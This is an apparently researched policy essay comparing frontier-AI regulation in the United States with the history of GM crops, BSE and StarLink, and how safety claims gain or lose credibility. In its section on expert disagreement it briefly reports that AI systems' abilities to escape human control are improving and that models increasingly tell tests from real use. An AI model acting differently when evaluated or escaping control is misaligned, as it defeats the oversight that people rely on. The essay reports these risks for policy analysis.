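Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, that would make a halt harder to obtain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators.

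Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for legislation that would restrict developers more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and "pacing the frontier". A legal speed limit would resemble the GM rules more than anything now in force, because a developer that reached it would have to wait. Such a limit would be more likely to become locked in if it stayed until officials agreed to lift it than if it lapsed without a new decision, as a FRONTIER order would.

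### Why AI companies want a federal law

In Europe, governments that favoured GM crops accepted strict common rules because they feared that national bans would divide the market. American AI companies also dislike a divided market, but they have asked Congress to override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in the early summer, and found that OpenAI had specified the override of state law far more fully than how risk would be measured or who would assess it.

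The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place new obligations on developers to disclose information, undergo outside audits or report incidents concerning catastrophic risk. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 consist largely of such obligations. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own agencies. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

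Differing local rules have had opposite effects in the GM crop and AI debates, mainly because of who votes on the common rules. In Europe, ministers from governments that had banned GM crops voted on the common rules in the Council, and with enough allies they could block anything weaker than they wanted. The governors of California, New York and Illinois have no vote in Congress, and the members their states elect need not defend state law. Obernolte and Peters both represent California, yet they are sponsoring a bill that would displace the state's SB 53.

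The states have nevertheless made it harder for Congress to override their laws without adding federal requirements. The Trump administration tried and failed to put an override into two bills in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Trump then warned states not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, the Great American AI Act, within weeks of Illinois passing its bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The draft combined the override with new federal duties for frontier developers. The later bill includes licensed outside assessors and emergency halts, which the three state laws lack, so state action may have made federal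 proposals stricter after all.

Federal pressure has stopped some state AI bills. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah. The bill died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then unseated a state senator, so opposing the White House did not end his career, though one local race is weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

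Supporters of strict rules disagree about whether to accept a federal framework that overrides state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic opposed any override unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework Anthropic was proposing. Critics of Anthropic's October draft thought the company had dropped that standard. Its head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

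Congress has passed neither bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the differing state laws to survive the change, though they think a federal standard is possible. President Trump could veto such a standard.

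### Data centres and classrooms

Restrictions on data centres resemble the GM rules more than laws on frontier models do. A developer needs planning permission and a grid connection before it can build, so officials can stop a project by not deciding. A town board, a county, a utility regulator and, in some places, the voters may each be able to refuse it. A ban also leaves few people to argue for its repeal, because a town without a data centre has no technicians who work at one and no school budget that relies on its taxes. Europe similarly had few GM farmers to argue for looser rules.

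Some of these restrictions will expire without being repealed. The moratoriums Maine voters approved in November last six months, whereas the complete bans other towns approved have no time limit. Money may persuade some towns to change their minds, especially if they lose an employer and can see a neighbour's tax receipts. Seed companies never had a comparable financial incentive to offer European villages.

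American legislators have also proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026). It would have to pass both chambers and get past a president who opposes slowing AI down. If it passed, how it was set to end would matter a lot. New Zealand's moratorium on GM organisms had a fixed end date and expired on schedule, despite protests. The five European governments that halted GM approvals asked for labelling rules instead of setting an end date, and planting did not resume once they had the rules. A construction ban that lasted "until safeguards are in place" would invite the same open-ended argument about whether the safeguards were good enough.

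The Tony Blair Institute considers moratoriums a blunt response to public anger. It argues that they slow innovation and send investment abroad without solving the problems people complain about. It compares them with the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, when public anxiety and hasty political decisions contributed to decades of stagnation and so to higher emissions. The nuclear example shows that a restriction can do harm long after the event that prompted it. But the institute also cites Dublin, where worries about electricity led to limits on new grid connections that it describes as temporary. Its argument is much stronger against bans with no end date than against pauses that give a grid time to catch up with demand.

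School bans should be easier to lift. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). A district can drop its ban without another district's consent. Students can also use AI at home, so there will still be people who might want a ban lifted.

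Research is unlikely to force school boards to reconsider their AI bans soon. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review which found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect, and that their results were mixed. A school board that wants to keep its ban can say that nobody has shown a reliable benefit, just as European ministers could say that nobody had proved GM crops harmless.

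### Permissive rules can last too

American farmers, grain merchants and food companies have built their businesses around GM crops, so a strict new law would disrupt nearly all of the country's soya production. AI could become entrenched in the same way. A bank that has rebuilt its customer service around an AI model will resist a rule that might take the model away, and so will customers who rely on it. A lack of restrictions may then become locked in, just as restrictions can, because changing the rules would disrupt everyone who has adapted to them.

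Both federal proposals could strengthen this effect. Under Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. A model would therefore become harder to block as more people came to depend on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Wide use would probably increase the benefits, so a popular model could carry more risk than an obscure one and still pass.

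If Congress passed a weak law and barred the states from going further, strengthening it would require the approval of both chambers and usually the president. Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft could therefore forestall stronger regulation, particularly because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The FRONTIER Act is less rigid because officials would have to review their requirements for safety frameworks every year. But its section on state law has no end date, whereas the override of state law that Congress debated in 2025 would have lasted ten years.

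Restrictive rules could also gain defenders who benefit from them. The FRONTIER Act would license private organisations to assess the largest developers, and those organisations would have an interest in keeping the assessments compulsory. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can. When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds weaken that accusation, because a newcomer would not face the heaviest duties until it had spent $10 billion.

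Public opinion currently favours more regulation. *Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, USC Schaeffer Institute, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 Americans, in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 78% said the same about data centres. Majorities of both parties agreed, though the share for AI was higher among Democrats (86%) than Republicans (68%).

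The survey also gives some evidence on whether dependence on AI makes people defend loose rules. Among people who used AI every day, 73% wanted more regulation of AI and data centres, compared with 76% of those who never used it. So far, heavy use hardly weakens demand for regulation. But the question did not mention any drawbacks, and a daily user who wants more oversight in general might still object to losing a particular chatbot. Distrust seems to explain part of the demand. On data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government, which would have to write the rules.

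Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that such feelings would eventually overturn permissive policy. It described a cycle in which promoters advertise a new technology's benefits, problems accumulate, the public demands action and politicians respond with rules based on documented evidence. The state laws of the following year fit this prediction fairly well, but the history of GM crops does not. In the United States, demand for strict rules was never strong enough to change much beyond labelling, and in Europe it produced restrictions without documented harm to health. Brookings expects that a backlash will correct policy, while the Tony Blair Institute expects that it will distort policy. A legislature can reduce the risk of lock-in in either case by writing an end date into both bans and overrides, so that keeping them requires a new vote.

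## Scientific consensus and public opinion

European governments kept farmers from growing most GM crops although nobody had documented harm to health. Supporters of the crops often say the public ignored the science. This criticism is fair on food safety, where scientists largely agree and much of the public does not believe them. It is weaker on farming and the environment, where the evidence is mixed. It hardly applies to the gravest risks of AI, because specialists disagree about them.

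### What the consensus on GM food covers

Scientists agree that the GM foods now on sale are as safe to eat as conventional ones, but this consensus does not extend to every possible GM food. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, a review in the journal Biology, includes the usual condition that each new food needs testing before it reaches the market.

The 2016 review by the US National Academies sets out the evidence for this consensus most fully. A committee of 20 people from different disciplines examined almost 900 publications, heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public comments. It used several kinds of evidence on health, each with known weaknesses. Many of the trials of GM food in rodents were too small to detect a modest effect, but there were a lot of trials, and together they showed no sign of harm. Records of livestock health from before and after farmers switched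 to GM feed showed no sign of harm either. Chemical analyses found differences between GM plants and their conventional relatives, but these fell within the range found among conventional varieties.

The National Academies committee also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with rates in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little. If GM food caused cancer, obesity, kidney disease or autism, rates should have risen faster in North America after its introduction, but they did not. The comparison is crude because the two continents differ in many other ways, and nobody had followed individual eaters for decades. The committee accepted that it could have missed a subtle or slow effect, as researchers could with any new food.

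The committee was less enthusiastic about the crops' yields than many of their promoters. Insect-resistant maize and cotton lost less of the harvest where pests were bad and sprays worked poorly, but national yields of maize, cotton and soybeans rose no faster after American farmers adopted GM seed than before. Both findings can be true, because breeders were already raising yields every year and a gain confined to infested fields is hard to see in a national average. The committee also warned that farmers who buy GM seed may have other advantages over those who don't, which is a reason for caution about the yield gains that Klümper and Qaim reported.

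The committee called evolved resistance a major agricultural problem. Weeds in many places had become resistant to glyphosate. Insects adapted more slowly where American regulators required crops to contain a high dose of Bt toxin and farmers to plant some ordinary crops nearby. These ordinary plants, called a refuge, sustain insects that the toxin can still kill. When one of these insects mates with a rare resistant one, their offspring usually have only partial resistance, and the high dose kills them. Where farmers neglected such measures, resistance sometimes spread, and in India the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, is now widely resistant to two Bt toxins. So specialists can agree that Bt cotton is safe and still disagree about how long it will work in a given country.

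Expert bodies also disagree about glyphosate. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller as probably carcinogenic to humans, and EFSA then concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. Farmers also use glyphosate on other crops, and the consensus on GM food does not settle this dispute. But the dispute is relevant to shoppers who worry about residues on glyphosate-tolerant soya.

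The committee refused to give an overall verdict on GM crops because only two engineered traits were in wide use. It thought compulsory labels were not justified to protect health, but added that labelling also involves value choices that a technical assessment can't settle.

### A gap of 51 points

In 2014 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to the American public and to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Live Science's *From GMOs to Climate, Public Disagrees with Scientists* reports samples of 2,002 adults and 3,748 scientists. Among the scientists, 88% said GM food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public, while 57% of the public called it unsafe. Pew found no wider gap on any of the 13 subjects it compared, which included evolution, vaccines and climate change.

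The scientists came from every discipline, and probably few had studied GM food themselves. The 88% figure therefore measures how much scientists trust their colleagues' work, which is weaker evidence of safety than the work itself. The same scientists were less likely than the public to favour fracking and much less likely to favour offshore oil drilling, so the figure does not simply reflect a liking for technology.

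Two-thirds of the public said that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops, so many people did not think they were contradicting an established finding. Hearing that most scientists consider the food safe will do little to persuade someone who thinks scientists don't understand its effects.

The rapid improvement that a later Pew survey seemed to show may reflect a change in the question. The first survey asked whether GM food was safe, while the second asked how it compared with other food. Genetic Literacy Project's *Americans don’t trust scientists on GMOs, but are warming to GM foods* (2016) reports that only 39% in the later survey thought GM food was worse for their health. A person who distrusts most supermarket food could have answered "unsafe" to the first question and "no worse" to the second without changing their mind.

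### Two experiments on rats

The two best-known scientific challenges to the consensus came from feeding trials. Árpád Pusztai, a protein scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, was using public money to test potatoes that carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that poisons some insects. The potatoes were not for sale or meant for people to eat.

Pusztai fed some rats the GM potatoes, others ordinary potatoes, and a third group ordinary potatoes with the lectin mixed in. If the lectin was the cause of any harm, the third group should have shown it too. The rats on GM potatoes had a thicker stomach lining, but the rats on the mixture did not, so Pusztai blamed genetic modification itself. That would have been alarming if true, because breeders used similar methods to make other GM crops. In the summer of 1998, before publishing anything, he said on British television that the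 rats had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems, and that he would not eat such food himself.

Pusztai's reasoning required the GM potatoes to match the ordinary ones in everything except the new gene, but they did not. One GM line had 20% less protein than the other, and starch and sugar levels also varied. Any of these differences might have affected the rats. Pusztai replied that he had equalised the protein and energy in the diets, and he regarded the differences as further evidence that modification had unexpected effects. Reviewers for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, also found that he had used too few rats and the wrong statistical methods.

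The institute first praised his research, then suspended him, seized his data, banned him from speaking publicly and did not renew his contract. It also told the press, wrongly, that he had tested potatoes containing a different lectin, one known to poison mammals. Robert May, the government's chief scientific adviser, and the agriculture minister Jack Cunningham repeated the mistake and said the results were no surprise. In February 1999 Friends of the Earth organised a statement by 22 scientists who supported him. The Lancet, a medical journal, published some of the data that October. Five of its six reviewers had favoured publication, one of them partly to avoid suspicion of a conspiracy. The article reported changes in the gut but made no claim about growth or immunity, the two effects that had caused the alarm.

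In September 2012, Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, published a two-year trial of glyphosate-tolerant maize and the weedkiller Roundup. Newspapers printed his photographs of rats with huge tumours. He had used 200 rats, in groups of ten, from a strain that often develops tumours in old age. For each sex, nine groups received the maize, the weedkiller or both, and only one received neither.

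Groups of ten are too small for this purpose. Suppose that half of all such rats develop tumours whatever they eat. A given group of ten then has about a 17% chance of containing seven or more rats with tumours, and the chance that at least one of nine treated groups will do so is about 82%. A researcher could therefore expect to find a group with this many tumours even if the maize and the weedkiller were harmless.

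The journal retracted the article in November 2013 because the results were inconclusive, not because of fraud. Another journal republished it in June 2014. Séralini had released a book and a film alongside the study. He had also made journalists sign agreements not to show the article to other scientists before publication, so the first reports appeared without independent criticism.

Both claims survived, probably in part because critics could show only that the experiments had failed to prove harm. Anyone who wanted proof of safety still had to trust other studies, many of them from the companies that sold the seed. A photograph of a rat with a tumour is also much easier to remember than an objection about sample size. The treatment of Pusztai gave people a reason to suspect suppression, and the officials who dismissed him had got a basic fact wrong. Séralini won a libel case against a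 French critic who had attacked him over funding from Greenpeace. The judge noted the critic's own ties to the biotechnology industry but gave no opinion on the science. The Federation of German Scientists later gave both men its whistleblower award.

### Does ignorance explain the opposition?

Many scientists concluded that the public opposed GM food because it didn't understand genetics. Social scientists call this the deficit model, the belief that people reject a technology because they lack scientific knowledge and will accept it once they are informed. Ignorance of genetics was indeed common. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (2006) recalls that more than 30% of Europeans in surveys of the 1990s appeared to think that only GM tomatoes contained genes.

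Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked 501 Americans how strongly they opposed GM food, how concerned they were about it and how well they thought they understood it. Respondents then judged 15 statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", as true or false. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored on the test and the higher they rated their own understanding. Among the most extreme opponents, those with the lowest scores tended to rate their understanding highest.

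In samples from France and Germany, strong opponents also rated their own knowledge highly, but their lower test scores could have been due to chance. But in a much larger European survey from 2005, opponents knew less in 20 of 25 countries. The pattern also held for gene therapy. For climate change it was too weak to be statistically significant, perhaps because Americans' views on that subject follow their party.

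These results support the first half of the deficit model, but the differences are small. On the American test, scores could range from −45 to 45, and each step up the seven-point scale of opposition was associated with a score about 1.35 points lower. The most extreme opponents would therefore score only about eight points below people with no objection. In the French part of the 2005 survey, knowledge accounted for less than 3% of the variation in opposition. Dan Kahan's American data showed a similarly weak link.

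Well-educated people can also be overconfident. Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers’ knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found that people who overestimated their knowledge saw more risk and less benefit in GM food. Consumers with more education and higher incomes were more likely to overestimate what they knew. *How does Information Exposure Affect Public Attitudes Toward GMO in China* cites one study in which better educated people were more sceptical of GM crops, and describes the link between knowledge and acceptance as weak and unstable.

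The second half of the model, that information will win people over, has less support. Durant and Legge (2005) analysed the 1999 Eurobarometer to see whether people who understood the science were more supportive of GM food. They concluded that campaigns to teach the public the science might achieve little and could even backfire. Trust in government was a better predictor of support, so they suggested that officials should instead show that they were able and willing to protect the public. But a single survey can't show what a campaign would do, because none of the respondents had been through one. In the pilot study by Scott and colleagues, which was closer to a direct test, reading ten arguments for GM food made little difference.

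### Questions the science did not address

Wynne did not deny that the public was ignorant of genetics, but he pointed out that scientists are ignorant of most sciences too, and that ignorance does not explain why people reject some technologies and welcome others. He argued that people were asking questions a risk assessment does not answer. They wanted to know what would happen if the crops had effects nobody had predicted, who would be in charge then, and whose purposes the technology served. Because these assessments deal with effects scientists already know to look for, an official who answered every worry by citing a risk assessment seemed to deny that surprises were possible.

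May had complained that people expected life to be free of risk. Wynne thought nearly the reverse was true, because people in open-ended discussions took uncertainty for granted and objected when institutions would not admit it. Most did not want the technology stopped, but they wanted officials to acknowledge what they didn't know, plan for surprises and allow a debate about the innovation's purpose. An EU-funded project supported this view, finding no evidence that ignorance and a wish for zero risk explained the resistance, according to Times Higher Education's *EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes to biotechnology* (2002). The support isn't independent, though, because Wynne was a main author of the project's final report, *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*.

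Another of those authors, Claire Marris, watched scientists at an OECD workshop on engineered plants in September 2000. She writes in *Public perceptions of transgenic products* (2001) that speakers tended to begin or end by saying how their work would benefit society, for example by feeding a growing population. Their research did not test whether people went hungry because the world grew too little food. A critic who doubted that claim was disputing economics and politics, and genetics could not have resolved the disagreement.

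One finding by Fernbach and colleagues seems to count against Wynne. When they asked opponents for their main reason for opposing the crops, 73% chose food safety or health, and extreme opponents chose it more often than moderate ones. If that is their real concern, the science does address it, and many of them are mistaken about it.

Doezema (2019), in *Why Science Can't Break the GMO Stalemate*, suggests why objectors might talk about safety even when they care about something else. American regulators consider only a narrow range of objections, so people who want to be heard learn to talk about risk. When the Food and Drug Administration asked for comments on the environmental effects of a GM salmon, it received about 38,000 and set aside all but about 90 because the rest did not address its analysis. This explanation is plausible for campaigners and lawyers, but less so for someone filling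 in an anonymous questionnaire that also offers moral, environmental and political reasons. Many ordinary opponents probably both thought the food might make them ill and distrusted the people who told them it would not. Better information could correct their belief about the food only if they trusted whoever supplied it.

### Specialists who disagree about AI

Scientists have reached no consensus on AI risk comparable to the one on GM food. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability of extinction and did not say that existing models were dangerous,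 so people with quite different views could sign it.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 specialists helped to write, came out in February 2026. It is the nearest thing AI has to the National Academies' review, and differs from it most in what it could conclude. The specialists judged that AI systems then lacked the abilities to escape human control, but that these abilities were improving. They reported wide disagreement about how likely this escape was. They also described an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may act too late.

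Some people who build AI models rate the danger much higher than most of the public would expect from a developer. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within ten years at above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* also reports that he considered current models low-risk. His estimate is a judgment about systems that nobody has built yet, not an experimental result.

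Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put forward a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

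Hubinger and these three disagree mainly about how AI's abilities will develop and whether people will be able to control the results, not about today's products. The scientists who assessed GM maize had an easier task because they could compare it with a nearly identical plant, feed both to animals, and see what had happened on a continent where people had eaten it for twenty years. Developers replace a frontier model within months, so a good safety record for one is only weak evidence that the next is safe. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so their test results may be less reliable than those of feeding trials.

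The deficit model is hard to apply to AI risk. Fernbach and colleagues could mark people's answers to questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms because scientists know the answers. There is no established answer for how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so nobody can show that either the frightened or the calm part of the public is wrong.

Both sides of the AI debate still assume, as the deficit model does, that informing people will change their views. Promoters think people would welcome AI if they understood its benefits, and some safety campaigners think people would demand action if they understood its dangers. The evidence doesn't support the campaigners either, because most American voters who already think extinction is likely still don't make AI a priority.

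### Hopeful experts and a doubtful public

The gap between experts and the public over the benefits of AI looks similar to the one over GM food. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew found among authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| View | Experts | Public |
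|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Worry that government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about what AI would do, but almost as distrustful of AI companies and as doubtful that government was willing to regulate them. Teaching the public to think like these experts would raise enthusiasm for AI but would hardly reduce the demand for regulation.

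An expert can expect AI to do the country good on balance and still put the chance of disaster at one in ten. Pew asked whether GM food already on sale was safe, whereas the first question in the table calls for a twenty-year forecast. Most AAAS members had no stake in GM crops, but people who present papers at AI conferences have chosen to work on AI, and many earn their living from it. The AI experts' views date from 2024, before the models and incidents of 2026.

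Among experts, 76% expect to benefit personally from AI, compared with 24% of the public, perhaps because AI researchers are well placed to gain from it and people who fear for their jobs are not. Both groups could be right about themselves. In the GM controversy, scientists and shoppers disagreed about whether the same food was safe, so they could not both have been right.

Wynne's questions apply to AI with little change. People still want to know who is in charge, what the technology is for and what will happen if it does something nobody predicted. Regulators could at least reply that GM crops had passed their tests, whereas leading specialists are asking the same questions about frontier AI.

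People who fear AI therefore have more expert support than people who feared GM food did. In 1999, someone who thought GM food was dangerous had to rely on scientists such as Pusztai, whose findings most of his colleagues rejected, whereas someone who fears losing control of AI can quote the people who build it. European governments that kept a GM maize off the market had to disregard EFSA, their own scientific adviser. A government deciding whether to halt a frontier model could find leading experts to support either choice.

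## How safety claims lose credibility

Most people cannot test a soybean or an AI model, so they depend on what companies, officials and scientists tell them. Part of the argument over any new technology is therefore about whom to believe. Even a true safety claim can give people no reason to change their minds if they think the speaker would have made it even if it were false.

### How much a claim should move a listener

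One way to measure a statement's credibility is by how much it should change a listener's belief. In an invented example, a listener thinks a new product is 90% likely to be safe, and then a public body declares it safe. The body declares 95% of safe products safe, but also 90% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such products, it would declare 855 of the 900 safe ones safe, along with 90 of the 100 unsafe ones. The listener should now think the product is about 90.5% likely to be safe (855/945), about half a percentage point more than before.

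A stricter body also clears 95% of safe products but only 20% of unsafe ones. It clears 855 safe products and 20 unsafe ones, so its approval should raise the listener's estimate to 855/875, or about 97.7%. The two bodies differ only in how often they clear unsafe products.

| What the listener should believe | Body that clears 90% of unsafe products | Body that clears 20% of unsafe products |
|---|---|---|
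| Before hearing anything | 90% | 90% |
| After the body calls the product safe | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| After the body declines to call it safe | 81.8% | 36% |

A stricter body can also do a product far more damage than a lenient one by withholding approval. A government that wants people to believe its assurances therefore has to accept that the same officials will sometimes alarm the public.

Real listeners don't know these percentages, so they guess them from the speaker's past behavior, including on other subjects. A single bad episode can change the guess a lot. The speaker's honesty matters less than one might expect, because an official who sincerely believes everything is safe will approve dangerous products as readily as a liar would.

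### British assurances about beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, became an epidemic in British cattle because their feed contained recycled animal protein. Officials thought the danger to people was remote. In May 1990 researchers at Bristol University found that cats could catch the disease. A microbiologist told a newspaper that people should stop eating beef until half the country's herds had been destroyed. Two days later, according to The Independent, the agriculture ministry under John Gummer issued a press release headed "British Beef is Safe: Gummer".

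On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. By the time the official inquiry reported in 2000, the human form of the disease had killed or was killing more than 80 people, most of them young. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that the government had not lied. It had taken scientific advice and introduced sensible precautions, though sometimes late. But it had been so preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction that it never told the public there might be a risk to people. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that the public felt betrayed by the 1996 announcement.

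The inquiry did find some concealment in the first six months after the disease was discovered. Its chairman, Lord Phillips, said the failure after that was one of balance, according to The Independent. A speaker in a Commons debate on the findings complained that the official line had not allowed that any other view might be valid (Hansard, 2001).

Officials trying to prevent alarm will say much the same thing whether a risk is tiny or merely unproven. Before 1996, many people probably thought the ministry was like the stricter body in the example. Afterwards they had reason to think it was closer to the lax one, and that its earlier assurances had never been strong evidence of safety.

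Reassurance also made the beef less safe. The government had not told the people enforcing the precautions that human lives might depend on these measures, and the BSE Inquiry found that the general belief that beef was safe made enforcement less rigorous. Admitting uncertainty would have frightened some shoppers, but it would also have given slaughterhouses and inspectors a better reason to follow the rules.

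American GM soya reached Britain within a year of the announcement. The cattle epidemic had given people reason to doubt the officials who were now vouching for the soya, though it was no evidence about the soya itself.

### Monsanto's advertisements

In the summer of 1998 Monsanto spent about £1 million on advertisements in the British press as part of its European campaign. Meanwhile its own pollster, the American firm Greenberg Research, was measuring public opinion, and someone leaked the results to Greenpeace. BioWorld reported that the share of Britons who found GM food unacceptable had risen from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998, and the share who were extremely negative had risen from 20% to a third.

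These figures don't show that the advertisements backfired. Opinion was already moving against GM food, Pusztai's television interview about his rats came that summer, and nobody polled a comparable country without the campaign. The advertisements may have worked on the people they were meant for. edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* reports that Monsanto was aiming at the upper end of British society, and Greenberg found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite".

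Still, the campaign clearly failed to stop the slide. Everyone expects a seed company to call its seed safe, so the advertisements gave a doubtful reader almost no information. Citing somebody else's judgement might have worked better, but support had fallen in Monsanto's focus groups when researchers told participants that British food safety agencies had approved the seed. In the worked example, approval from even the laxest body doesn't lower confidence. It would do so only if people thought officials were more likely to approve dangerous products than safe ones. More plausibly, the mention of food regulators reminded participants of beef, or made them realise that there was a risk to assess.

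Supermarkets had the credibility that Monsanto lacked. Greenberg interviewed six chains and found executives who resented being left to win the public over on the company's behalf. One called the use of commodity crops a public-relations disaster, because shoppers had been told to "lump it". Several were open to a moratorium that would get them out of the argument.

In 1999 the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's watchdog, upheld four complaints against Monsanto's advertising campaign. One advertisement said the company had carried out rigorous safety tests throughout its 20 years in biotechnology. According to The Independent's *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim*, the watchdog consulted scientists and found that Monsanto's research before 1983 had concerned how to modify plants, not what the plants might do to people or the environment. Other advertisements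 had implied that Britain had approved Monsanto's GM potatoes and tomatoes, or had quoted academics without making clear that experts disagreed. Monsanto apologised in a published reply, but said it had shown evidence of 16 years of testing and pointed out that the watchdog had rejected most of the complaints.

Monsanto said in its campaign that its testing programme had lasted twenty years, when it had lasted sixteen. The shorter period is hardly less reassuring, but this was one of the few claims in the campaign that an outsider could check. Readers who could not judge the toxicology could reasonably wonder how careful Monsanto had been with its other claims.

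### Maize that was meant only for animals

American officials failed to keep their promise to control StarLink maize. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved it in 1998 for animal feed and industrial use only, because its insect-killing protein, Cry9C, had some characteristics of a food allergen. The protein withstood heat and might be slow to digest. The seed company had to get farmers to sign agreements to use the crop only as feed.

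Taylor and Tick's *The StarLink Case* explains why relying on farmers to keep StarLink maize out of food was a weak safeguard. Only the farmer knows for certain what is in a load, and the farmer controls only the first sale. After that, grain merchants mix maize from many farms. The EPA had also not required the company to supply a test for Cry9C, the protein that distinguished StarLink, so food inspectors had no way to look for it. If someone had asked the government in August 2000 whether StarLink was in food, officials would presumably have said no, whether or not it was.

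Genetically Engineered Food Alert, a coalition of GM food opponents, had a laboratory test taco shells from a shop near Washington, and the laboratory found StarLink, a genetically modified maize. The Washington Post published the result on 18 September 2000. The biotechnology industry first suggested that the test could be wrong, according to Natural Products Insider's *Yo Quiero Answers*. Four days after the Post's report, Kraft, which sold the shells, confirmed the finding and recalled them. Companies eventually recalled more than 300 products, although StarLink had never covered even half a percent of American maize land.

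The campaigners had an obvious interest in finding contamination. People still had good reason to believe them because Kraft could repeat the test, and a claim's credibility does not depend much on who makes it when anyone can check it.

The government's handling of the health question was more persuasive than its original promise. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found 28 people who seemed to have had allergic reactions after eating maize products, and took blood samples. A Food and Drug Administration laboratory tested the samples for antibodies to Cry9C without knowing whose they were, and an independent laboratory confirmed the results. CDC (2001) reported that none of the samples showed an allergic response to the protein. It said only that it had found no evidence that StarLink had made anyone ill, and did not declare the maize safe.

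The EPA also said that it would stop approving GM crops for feed alone, in effect admitting that the split approval had been a mistake. American farmers kept planting more Bt maize, and no supermarket revolt followed. The agencies' openness may have helped, but they also had an easier task than the British government, since nobody could show that StarLink had hurt anyone and Americans had not recently been through anything like BSE.

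### What openness and labels did for trust

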